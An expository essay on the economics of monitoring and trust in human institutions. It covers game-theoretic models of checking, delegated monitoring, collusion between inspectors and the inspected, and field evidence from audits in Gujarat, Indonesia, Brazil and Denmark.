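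By a rough estimate, a reporting rate of 21% was too low to deter cheating, because each report reached only one person. If that person retaliates by cheating, the original cheat gets 20 points less in the next round, which deters a gain of 5 points only if the reporting rate is at least 26% (5 ÷ (0.95 × 20)). The formula above gives a threshold of only 1.8% with these payoffs, where g is one-third, because it assumes that detection ends all cooperation. The rough estimate fits what happened when Kamei and Nesterov added a public record that showed reports to all of a player's later partners. Subjects still reported only 28% of moves when reporting cost a point, but they cooperated significantly more than subjects who couldn't report at all. The improvement was significant only in the second half of the experiment.

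## Trust as checking less often

A buyer who starts by opening every crate from a new supplier usually opens fewer once the first few turn out fine. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a shortcut like this that spares people from working out everything that could go wrong each time they deal with someone. Han and colleagues turned the idea into a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and *Disentangling trust from cooperation* extended their model to other games and to players who make mistakes.

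Both papers define trusting a partner as checking that partner less often after good experience. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Goeschl and Jarke quote, similarly described trust as two decisions, one to deal with someone and another not to monitor them. On this view, trust differs from cooperation, although many experiments have used one to measure the other. A workshop that sends good parts but tests everything it receives is cooperating without trusting. Researchers can measure trust by counting checks, without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. But a low count doesn't always indicate trust, because a workshop that always cheats has no use for checks either.

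### Five strategies and their payoffs

The players in the previous section had to randomise at exact rates and examine each other. In this model, each player simply follows one of five rules:

- Always cooperate, and never check.
- Always defect, and never check.
- Play tit-for-tat, which means paying c every round to find out what to copy.
- Be a *trusting cooperator*. This player starts with tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, the player cooperates every round and checks only with probability q. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
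- Be an *exploiter*, who cooperates until the partner trusts them and then defects in every remaining round.

Suppose the two workshops trade for 50 rounds, with θ = 3, c = 0.25 and q = 0.25. As before, mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual cheating 0. A workshop that cheats a cooperator gets 1.5, and the victim loses 0.5.

Two tit-for-tat players pay for a check every round, so each averages 0.75. Two trusting cooperators check in each of the first three rounds and then in about 12 of the remaining 47. Each pays for roughly 15 checks instead of 50, and so averages 0.93.

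An exploiter who meets a trusting cooperator earns 0.75 in each of the first three rounds, because it also has to check while it builds trust. It then earns 1.5 a round until a check exposes it, which takes four rounds on average. After that it earns nothing. Its average over the whole game is 0.17 a round. The next table shows what changes if the trusting cooperator checks only 4% of the time.

| Average payoff per round | q = 0.25 | q = 0.04 |
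|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat facing tit-for-tat | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trusting cooperator facing another | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Exploiter facing a trusting cooperator | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trusting cooperator facing an exploiter | −0.21 | −0.30 |

Checking less often saves honest partners 0.05 a round but earns the exploiter about ten times as much. If q fell below about 2%, an exploiter would earn more from a trusting cooperator than another trusting cooperator would.

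### How strategies spread

These players don't calculate which rule is best. They copy each other. In a population of 100, one player occasionally compares their average payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and may switch to the other's rule. The probability of switching is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

where β measures how much the difference matters. Both papers mostly set β to 0.1, which makes imitation quite random. A player who earns 0.76 a round less than someone else copies them 52% of the time, and a player who earns 0.76 more still copies them 48% of the time. This slight advantage adds up over many comparisons, but a worse rule sometimes spreads by luck.

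Very rarely, a player tries a rule at random. The new rule then either dies out or takes over, so everyone follows the same rule nearly all of the time. Both papers measure a rule's success by the share of time that everyone follows it.

A lone exploiter among trusting cooperators does badly, but exploiters do better than trusting cooperators once there are enough of them. Two exploiters who meet earn only 0.045 a round each, but a trusting cooperator who meets an exploiter loses 0.21. With the payoffs above, exploiters do better once they make up 75% of the two groups combined if q is 0.25, but only 46% if q is 0.04. Checking less often therefore makes it easier for chance to push the share of exploiters past this threshold.

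### What happens as checks get more expensive

Han and colleagues used a stronger temptation to cheat: a player who cheated a cooperator gained 2, and the victim lost 1. The trusting cooperator was the most common strategy when the cost of a check, c, was between 0 and about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free, but it became much rarer as c rose. At high c, the population spent most of its time with everyone defecting. Even then, cooperation was more common than in a population that had only the first three strategies to choose from.

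A high c defeats a strategy that rarely checks because trust has trouble getting started. With the payoffs in the workshop example, two trusting cooperators still earn 0.7 a round even when a check costs 1, the full value of a round of cooperation. But a trusting cooperator who meets a permanent cheat never begins to trust, so they check every round and lose about 1 each time. Trusting cooperators therefore do better than cheats only if they already make up 60% of the population, compared with 22% when c is 0.25.

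This result assumes that players keep paying to check a partner they have already caught cheating. Unless players make mistakes, neither the permanent cheat nor the exploiter ever reforms, so these checks are useless. A player who gave up on a partner after the first bad crate would make the same moves and avoid nearly all of the cost. With c = 1, such players would need to make up only about 4% of the population for their strategy to be profitable. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much expensive checks damage trust.

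Which strategy does best depends on the stakes as well as on c. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs except c by a common factor. In games of about 20 rounds, permanent cheats did best when the stakes were a tenth of their normal size, because a check then cost two and a half times what a round of cooperation was worth. Trusting cooperators did best at moderate stakes. When the stakes were 1,000 times normal, exploiters took over and trusting cooperators almost disappeared. In longer games, trusting cooperators stayed the most common even at high stakes, because many rounds of cooperation made up for a few rounds of exploitation. Larger payoffs also make imitation less random in this model, so the high-stakes results combine the effect of the stakes themselves with the effect of less random imitation.

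Unless checks are free, an intermediate checking rate q is best. If q is too high, the trusting cooperator wastes money on checks, and if it is too low, exploiters thrive. When checks are cheap and q is very low, adding the two trust-based strategies reduces cooperation, because trusting cooperators miss exploiters that tit-for-tat players would have caught.

### Where trust helps most

Cooperation is especially hard to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma, so *Disentangling trust from cooperation* also looked at two milder games. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can leave to catch a hare. Neither gains by deserting a partner who stays, so the only reason to leave is fear that the partner will. An earlier version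 of the work, *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives mutual cooperation a payoff of 1 and mutual defection a payoff of 0 in its main examples of all three games.

| | Payoff for defecting on a cooperator | Payoff for the deserted cooperator | Effect of trust-based strategies on cooperation, without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
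| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | −1 | An increase at every c studied |
| **Snowdrift game** | 1.25 | 0.25 | Limited |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.1 | −1 | Little or none |

Trusting cooperators were common in all three games, but they raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt, tit-for-tat players help cooperation start, and then players who always cooperate replace them. Those who always cooperate avoid the cost of checking and risk little, since nobody gains by cheating them. The same paper concludes that making checks cheaper would increase cooperation less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

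Mistakes change this. Suppose each player makes the wrong move 2% of the time. Two tit-for-tat players have an 87% chance of at least one mistake in 50 rounds, and the first one sets off the cycle of retaliation described earlier. Trusting cooperators who check a quarter of the time miss three in four mistakes, so once they trust each other, the chance that either catches the other in a mistake is about 38%.

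In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when players erred 2–3% of the time. They also helped in the stag hunt once players made any errors. As errors became more frequent, trusting cooperators lost ground to players who always defected, though they were still fairly common at an error rate of 5%. Reducing q from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the two milder games and reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where overlooking a defection is more dangerous.

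### What the model leaves out

The modellers fixed θ and q, so players can't adjust them. θ may not matter much, because a permanent cheat fails the first check and a patient exploiter can get past any threshold, so a higher θ mostly delays the exploitation. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that their results held for other values of θ. But q matters a great deal, and a population that could adjust it might behave differently. For example, if exploiters became rare, players who checked less would earn slightly more, and q might drift down until exploitation became worthwhile again.

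In the model, lost trust also never returns. A trusting cooperator who catches one honest mistake checks every round from then on, whereas real partners often make up. If trust could recover, honest partners would lose less from a mistake, but exploiters could take advantage of the same partner again. They would first have to cooperate for a while to regain trust, which would limit their gains.

Finally, all the players have the same c, are equally good at deception, and can meet anyone else. The exploiter also knows exactly when its partner begins to trust, which Han and colleagues call the worst case for trusting cooperators. In practice an exploiter would have to find this out, so trusting cooperators are safer if they don't reveal their θ.

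### Do people check like this?

Goeschl and Jarke's trust experiment from the previous section gives the idea some support. Subjects paid to look after 47% of their trusting moves. Each player got 15 tokens in a round without trust. When trust was rewarded, the first player got 30 tokens and the second got 25, and when it was exploited, they got 5 and 50. Looking cost 5 tokens. With these payoffs, a trusting cooperator with θ = 3 and q = 0.25 would look in about 44% of 12 rounds. This is close to 47%, but it is weak evidence because many other rules would give a similar average. The timing also fits. After the fifth round, subjects usually trusted without looking, and they cut back only if their early checks had shown that the partner was trustworthy.

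Subjects who had to pay to see outcomes spent about 20 tokens each, or 7% of their earnings. After this expense, their pairs earned 46 tokens a round, the same as pairs who saw every outcome automatically. But the second players took more of the money as the game went on, and the first players' share fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six. When outcomes were automatically visible, it fell from 50% to 45%.

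Some second players therefore behaved like exploiters. Second players expected to be looked at less often in later rounds, and those who cheated put the chance of a look at 47% on average, against 68% for those who didn't. The first players, by contrast, expected as much honesty as subjects who could look for free did. They apparently used the early rounds to judge their partner's character, and didn't allow for the possibility that the partner would behave differently once they rarely looked.

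In the version published in 2017, Goeschl and Jarke report another condition, in which the first player could never find out what the second had done. Pairs still achieved almost half of the possible gains, so much of the trust in this game doesn't depend on checking. The model can explain this trust only through players who always cooperate.

*The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* (Ma, Sanfey and Ma, 2020) examines how people decide that they know enough. Each of 37 participants made 240 decisions about whether to invest €6 with a stranger. The investment grew to €24, which the stranger could split equally or keep. Before deciding, the participant could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the stranger had repaid or cheated an earlier investor. The strangers were in fact computer-generated. Tiles were free for half of the decisions and cost 5 cents each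 for the other half.

Participants turned fewer tiles when they had to pay. Ma and colleagues then compared several rules for when to stop. The worst-fitting rule, like the rule with θ, is to stop when good outcomes outnumber bad ones (or the reverse) by enough. The best-fitting rule is to stop when the participant is sufficiently certain how reliable the stranger is. The two rules give different results when the record is mixed. After eight good tiles and eight bad ones, a participant using the first rule is no closer to stopping than at the start, but one using the second has learned that the stranger repays about half the time and can stop.

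This is evidence against the exact form of the trusting cooperator's threshold, but not against the idea that trust means checking less often. Participants dealt with each stranger only once, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would have checked later.

In some trials, participants believed that the stranger would learn how many tiles they had turned, and they turned fewer, even when tiles were free. Most thought that a stranger who knew about a long investigation would be less likely to repay them. If they were right, a visible check costs c and also makes repayment less likely.

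### When not looking is a signal

People can also earn trust by visibly choosing not to look. We tend to think better of a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper than of one who first asks how many pages it has. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a game. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount they would earn by defecting, which is usually low but occasionally very high. They may open it before choosing whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether the first looked and whether they cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

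Suppose each player gets 1 from a round of cooperation and δ is 0.9, so the whole relationship is worth 10 to each. If the first player defects, they get 2 in 80% of rounds and 20 in the rest, and the second player loses 10 either way.

If the second player doesn't mind the first player looking, the first player opens every envelope and defects when it contains 20, because that is more than the relationship is worth. The second player then loses 1.2 a round on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10) and would be better off leaving. If the second player instead leaves as soon as the first one looks, the first player gets only 5.6 on average by looking and defecting. That is less than the 10 the relationship is worth, so the first player does better to leave the envelope shut and cooperate.

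In general, cooperation without looking is stable if the value of the relationship is at least the *average* temptation. If the second player tolerates looking, the value has to be at least the *largest* temptation. With these payoffs, the first condition requires a δ of at least 0.82 and the second at least 0.95. Between those values, the players can cooperate only if the first one doesn't look.

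The second player gains nothing directly by punishing the first player for looking, since the first player may cooperate anyway. But if there is even a small chance that the first player will look, the second player should notice, because someone who looks may be waiting to defect when the temptation is large. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from many random mixtures. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, but others ended with everyone defecting, which is always an equilibrium. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) finds a similar advantage in a game without repetition, where not looking makes someone a more attractive partner.

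The reasons for not looking differ between the two models. A trusting cooperator stops checking the partner's conduct to save c, and does best if the partner doesn't know, since an exploiter could take advantage. A buyer who has stopped inspecting a supplier's crates should therefore keep quiet about it. In the envelope game, the player doesn't look at their own temptation. They would lose nothing by looking, and not looking helps only because the partner can see it. A supplier who agrees to replace faulty parts without first asking what they will cost should therefore let the buyer notice.

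Experiments provide some evidence for the signal. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, let one player pay to help someone, then had another decide how much money to entrust to the helper. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, a later project, used the same two stages in five experiments with 1,306 pairs each. In some, the second player could see whether the first had checked the personal cost before acting. Acting without checking signaled trustworthiness in people who helped a victim, but not in people who paid to punish a cheat.

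## Hiring someone else to do the checking

When several people need the same information, they can save money by sharing a checker. If n lenders each pay c to check on the same borrower, they spend nc in total, but an intermediary who checks for all of them spends only c. The lenders then need some assurance that the intermediary does the checking and passes on the money.

### Why a bank can be cheap to trust

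Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, argued that it costs little to keep an intermediary honest if it holds many independent loans. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gave a numerical example. A borrower needs $1 million for a project that will return $1.4 million with 80% probability and $1 million otherwise. The money comes from 10,000 lenders, who put in $100 each and want to earn 5% on average. Only the borrower sees the return, and checking it costs each lender $200. If they all checked, they would spend $2 million to monitor a $1 million loan.

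If nobody checks, the lenders can only threaten to close the project when the borrower pays less than promised. In the example, closure destroys everything, and the lenders have to go through with it even if the borrower can't pay. They get nothing 20% of the time, so they charge 31.25% interest. A lender who checked could see that the project had returned only $1 million and accept that instead. Checking would therefore cost $200 and save $200,000 on average.

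Suppose a banker collects the money as deposits and does the checking. The depositors can't see whether the banker checks, so they threaten to close the bank if it pays less than promised. If the bank makes only one loan, this arrangement achieves nothing. When the bank gets only $1 million back from the borrower, it can't pay its depositors their 5%, so it fails as often as the borrower would have.

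With two independent loans, the profit on one can cover the shortfall on the other. The bank fails only if both borrowers fall short, which happens 4% of the time. It can charge 18.9%, which is just enough to make checking worth the banker's while. The arrangement costs about $101,000 per loan: $40,000 from bank failures, $60,800 in profit for the banker and $200 for the check. (Diamond's total is $140,800, because it sets the failure of the whole two-loan bank against a single loan.)

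With more loans, good and bad luck cancel out. A bank with 100 independent loans at 10% interest could pay its depositors 5% unless more than half of the borrowers fell short, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. So the depositors almost never have to carry out their threat, and they never need to check the banker's books.

The bank loses this advantage if its loans tend to fail together. If both borrowers of the two-loan bank fell short at the same time more than about 9% of the time, the bank would have to charge over 31.25%, and the borrowers would do better without it. If a recession makes every borrower fall short one year in ten, the bank fails at least that often, however many loans it makes. Diamond recommended that banks hedge risks that monitoring can't reduce, such as changes in interest rates.

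### Giving the checker a reason to check

A principal can gain from hiring someone else to monitor an agent, even if that person is no better at monitoring. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares a principal who monitors the agent with a supervisor who uses the same method, assuming that neither the principal nor the supervisor can commit to monitoring. Delegation was profitable, partly because it gave the principal better control over incentives.

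For example, in the inspection game, finding a fault early saved the landlord £1,000 and a check cost £200, so the contractor skimped on 20% of houses (c/r). Suppose the landlord instead hires a surveyor, who pays for the checks and earns £4,000 for proof of a fault. The ratio c/r is now £200/£4,000, so the contractor skimps on only 5% of houses. The landlord's average cost falls from £400 a house to £115, of which £95 is damage and £20 is rewards.

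Strausz's other reason was that delegation lets the principal commit to more kinds of wage. A landlord who must pay a bonus for proven good work is reluctant to check, but a surveyor isn't, because the bonus doesn't come out of his pocket. Delegation was also essential in Melumad and Mookherjee's tax-audit model, where the government could not have matched the manager's results by committing to the same public totals itself.

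### Who checks the checker?

Depositors can judge a bank by whether it pays them, but many checkers produce only a report. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for mismatches, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays a bonus for clean reports, he will say the till matches, again without counting. If the pay is the same either way, he has no reason to count.

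In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

If the monitor's job is to watch a worker, the principal can sometimes secretly ask the worker to shirk. Suppose the landlord tells the contractor to leave gaps in one house in 20, and a check costs the surveyor £200. A surveyor who reports sealed joints without looking is right 95% of the time, so the landlord has to pay much more for correctly reporting gaps:

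- at least £4,000 (200/0.05) for correctly reporting gaps
- at least £211 (200/0.95) for correctly reporting sealed joints.

At these rates, a surveyor who looks earns £400 on average and spends £200, while one who guesses earns £200 whichever answer they give. Slightly higher rewards make looking the better choice. The landlord can then safely base the contractor's pay on the surveyor's reports.

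The landlord has to commit to these payments and be able to prove what the contractor was told to do. The rewards also have to grow as the tests get rarer. With gaps in one house in 100, the reward for reporting them is £20,000. The deliberate gaps cost money too, but Rahman notes that a harmless instruction would work, such as asking the worker to change the colour of his socks. Here, the landlord could have the contractor leave a coloured tag behind the boards.

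The scheme's main weakness is that the contractor can tell the surveyor what the instructions were. The surveyor then gives the right answer without looking, the contractor skips the work, and the landlord pays them both.

Many real tests avoid this problem because no worker knows the answer. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, and shops send in mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, has paid people to judge image quality and included some images whose quality was already known.

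Rahman also explained why the chain of checkers doesn't have to go on forever. If the surveyor finds a shortcut that no test can tell apart from a real check, reports based on the shortcut must be just as good at exposing a contractor who skimps, so the landlord doesn't need to prevent it.

### Bribes and threats

A contractor who faces a £5,000 penalty will pay up to £5,000 to keep a fault quiet, so the surveyor's £4,000 reward is too small to guarantee an honest report. But if the reward is more than £5,000, the contractor and surveyor can stage faults and share the difference. Strausz found that collusion limits the rewards a principal can use, but that delegation remains profitable.

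If the surveyor can also invent faults, the landlord might hire a second surveyor to check the first one's accusations, and a third to check the second's. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies an endless chain of such checkers, in which any two neighbours can make a deal. Suppose an accusation earns £5,000 and a false one has a 50% chance of being exposed. The penalty for a false accusation must then be at least £10,000 to deter it. The first surveyor would pay the second that much to stay silent, so the second's reward for exposing the first must also be at least £10,000. The required reward doubles with each further surveyor, so the third needs at least £20,000 and the tenth more than £2.5 million.

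Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit and checks sometimes miss a false accusation, nobody in the chain investigates honestly. At some point in the chain, the landlord can't pay a checker enough to do the work, so that checker's reports become worthless. The previous checker then has nothing to fear from them and stops working too, and so on back to the first. The proof assumes that no checker has ethical motives, and Strulovici sees the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on such motives.

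The agent can also threaten the monitor instead of paying them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this as a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor. If the principal intervenes only after a bad report, the agent knows from the intervention that the monitor has talked. Responding closely to reports deters bad conduct when the monitor is sure to be truthful, but it also makes it easier for the agent to punish a monitor for telling the truth.

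### What the number caught reveals

The simplest way to judge an inspector is by the number of offenders they catch. In the model in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority sees only this number. Suppose contractors' gains from skimping are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and each contractor skimps if the gain is more than qF.

| Houses checked (q) | Skimp if F = £1,000 | Caught | Skimp if F = £2,000 | Caught |
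|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| 25% | 75% | 19% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

With a £1,000 fine, the inspector catches 16% of contractors by checking either 20% or 80% of the houses. The authority can't tell which the inspector did, and checking 20% is less work. Therefore, no reward based on the number caught can get the inspector to check more than half of the houses, so at least half of the contractors skimp.

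Doubling the fine reduces skimping at any given rate of checks. But the number of skimping contractors caught now peaks when the inspector checks 25% of houses, so the authority can't get the inspector to check more than that, and half of the contractors still skimp. The two effects also cancel out in the paper's worked examples, although, according to the paper, a higher fine can also reduce deterrence.

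A higher penalty can backfire if it applies only to some offenders. Suppose half of the contractors gain £400 by skimping, the other half gain £900, and the fine is £1,000. The inspector catches the most people, almost 45% of all contractors, by checking just under 90% of houses, when only the second group skimps. Now suppose the fine for that group rises to £1,300. They stop skimping once the inspector checks 69% of houses, so the inspector can catch at most 35% of contractors when only that group skimps. Checking just under 40% of houses catches almost 40%, because everybody skimps at that rate. The authority can no longer get the inspector to check more than that, so both groups skimp.

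Bonuses for catching offenders can also backfire when the inspector cares about preventing violations. Such an inspector may already check so often that few people offend, and can then catch more offenders only by checking less, so that more people offend.

The authority needs another source of information. In schools, for example, high grades can mean good teaching or lenient marking, and many German states have introduced state-wide tests that help distinguish the two.

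### Paying auditors in Gujarat to tell the truth

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar remedy. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

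Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For these plants:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. They never audited plants of this type themselves.
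- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particulates and that 73% of plants were just below it. Repeat readings at the same plants showed that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

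Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme. Which part of the package mattered most is less clear, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

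The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit.

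Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warned that the effect could weaken over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

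## What field studies of oversight have found

Road audits in Indonesia, like the reform in Gujarat, seem to have been worth their cost. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A local committee ran each project, which cost about $8,900 on average. Committee members could steal by billing for materials they never bought or wages they never paid. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, selected at random by subdistrict, the committee learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

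Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because some sand always blows off the truck, Olken also had four short test roads built to measure how much material is lost without theft. The gap between a village's reported spending and the estimated cost of its road was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit.

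Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by only about 30%. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Embarrassment was a more realistic threat than prosecution, because the auditors read out their findings at a public village meeting.

The table shows Olken's estimate of the costs and benefits of auditing one village.

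| | US dollars per village |
|---|---|
| Longer-lasting road and other project benefits | +1,213 |
| Income lost by corrupt officials | −468 |
| Cost of the audit | −335 |
| Economic harm from the taxes that pay for it | −134 |
| Villagers' time at extra meetings | −31 |
| **Net benefit** | **+245** |

The result depends heavily on the value of a better road. Olken assumed that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41, because a thinner road wears out sooner. If the true figure were below about $2.70, the audits' costs would exceed their benefits. But the table also counts the officials' lost income as a cost to society, and leaving it out raises the net benefit to $713. A government that only wanted to recover its money would also choose to audit, since it would save $468 by spending $335.

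The Indonesian government probably shouldn't audit every village. The cost of auditing rises in proportion to the share of villages audited, but Olken suspected that auditing 25% or 50% of them might achieve most of the reduction in corruption. In Brazil, Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig studied 120 municipalities that learned in 2009 that 30 of them would be audited a year later. This raised the risk of an audit by only about 20 percentage points, yet it reduced the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption by about 20%. The two studies used different measures of corruption, so the comparison is rough.

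More direct evidence comes from a telephone fundraising company that paid its callers more if they secured more pledges. Callers could invent pledges, so the company phoned some of the supposed donors back. Daniel Nagin and three co-authors varied how many of the false pledges the company appeared to detect (*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, 2002). Many callers cheated more when detection seemed less likely, but a substantial share did not. Olken cites the study as evidence that each further increase in monitoring achieves less. The callers who didn't cheat more also matter for the choice of q, because checking people who would be honest anyway doesn't deter any cheating.

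### When neighbours do the checking

Olken also tested a cheaper alternative to auditors. Committees had to account for their spending at village meetings, but on Java it is rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head decided who got one. The researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations in some villages, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others, they enclosed an anonymous comment form with the invitations.

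Higher attendance at the meetings reduced theft of wages but not theft of materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending. A labourer knows whether he was paid and has good reason to complain if he wasn't, but the whole village shares the loss from thin gravel, so each villager would rather leave the complaint to someone else. All the missing money in an average project came to roughly $2,100, less than a dollar for each of the village's 2,500 or so adults, and few people would risk a quarrel with the village head over that amount.

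The comment forms seemed to help only when schools distributed them. In those villages, about 18% of spending on roads was missing, compared with 25% in villages without invitations or forms, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the method used. Theft didn't fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, perhaps because the heads favoured the village leaders' supporters.

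Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities in which mutual monitoring had worked for generations. They shared pastures, forests or irrigation water, and in many cases their rules made checking easy. Where farmers take turns using a canal, the next farmer is already waiting at the ditch when a turn ends. The farmer using the water would like to keep it a little longer, but the one waiting would notice at once. Checking takes the waiting farmer almost no effort and protects that farmer's own turn.

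In many of these communities, a first offence brought only a small penalty, and repeat offenders faced larger ones. The communities could be lenient because checking took few resources, whereas Becker's case for rare checks and heavy penalties assumes that it takes many.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed forests together. Members played a game in which they could contribute money to a joint project with an anonymous partner. About a third were conditional cooperators, who gave more if their partner gave more. Groups with a larger share of these people had more young trees per hectare. Patrolling a forest takes effort, and conditional cooperators spent more time doing it than people who gave nothing in the game.

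This suggests that some people will bear the cost of checking, c, to protect a shared resource even when others get most of the benefit. Such people may not need the elaborate procedures of the repeated-game theorems. But the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random, and living in a well-run group may also make people more cooperative.

### After the auditors leave

A check is more useful if it continues to deter after it ends. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. In each one, 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks examining accounts, visiting building sites and checking that public services existed. By February 2015, they had visited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

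Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, compared municipalities having their first audit with others that had been audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. A lottery chose which municipalities had an earlier audit, so this is good evidence that the audit caused the difference.

It is less obvious why a past audit should matter, since both groups were equally likely to be drawn in the next lottery. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors didn't know how many lotteries the government would hold, so they judged the risk by what they had seen. On this account, an audit raised the q that mayors expected. This would also explain why corruption fell by 7.5% after an audit in a neighbouring municipality, but only in towns with local media to report it.

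Audits also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by 20%. In a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, the fear of legal action accounted for 72% of the reduction in corruption, and the fear of losing an election for nearly all the rest. The reduction does not appear to come from mayors getting better at hiding theft, because second audits found no less corruption when they covered the same areas of spending as the first than when they covered different ones.

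The audits prevented losses of about R$567,000 a year per municipality, including the effect on neighbours. The largest team, 15 auditors working for two weeks, used 30 person-weeks. The fieldwork therefore paid for itself within a year as long as an auditor cost less than about R$19,000 a week, far more than public auditors earn. This calculation excludes the cost of the central office and the courts.

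Audits in Puerto Rico followed a timetable that politicians could predict, whereas mayors in Brazil could not tell when they would be audited. Gustavo Bobonis and co-authors found that corruption in Puerto Rico fell when a report was due just before an election, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds.

The Brazilian audits also had less effect on unelected officials. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption*, found that the only short-run improvement among bureaucrats was in management practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. The law provides for severe penalties against corrupt bureaucrats, but they may not expect to face them.

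### Records that exist anyway

Using a record that someone else has already made can be much cheaper than sending 15 people to a town to find out what happened there. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested how much such records matter for income tax in Denmark, where employers and banks report directly to the tax authority what they pay people. The authority selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups.

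Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that a third party had reported, but a substantial part of the income that only they reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, because people already declared almost all of it.

Under the same tax authority and the same penalties, people therefore reported one kind of income almost completely honestly and widely evaded tax on another. For wages, q is close to 1 at very little cost, because the employer has to keep payroll records anyway and a computer can compare them with the tax return. An employee who wants to cheat needs the employer's help, which is hard to arrange in a firm with many staff. A plumber and a customer can quickly agree on a cash payment that benefits them both.

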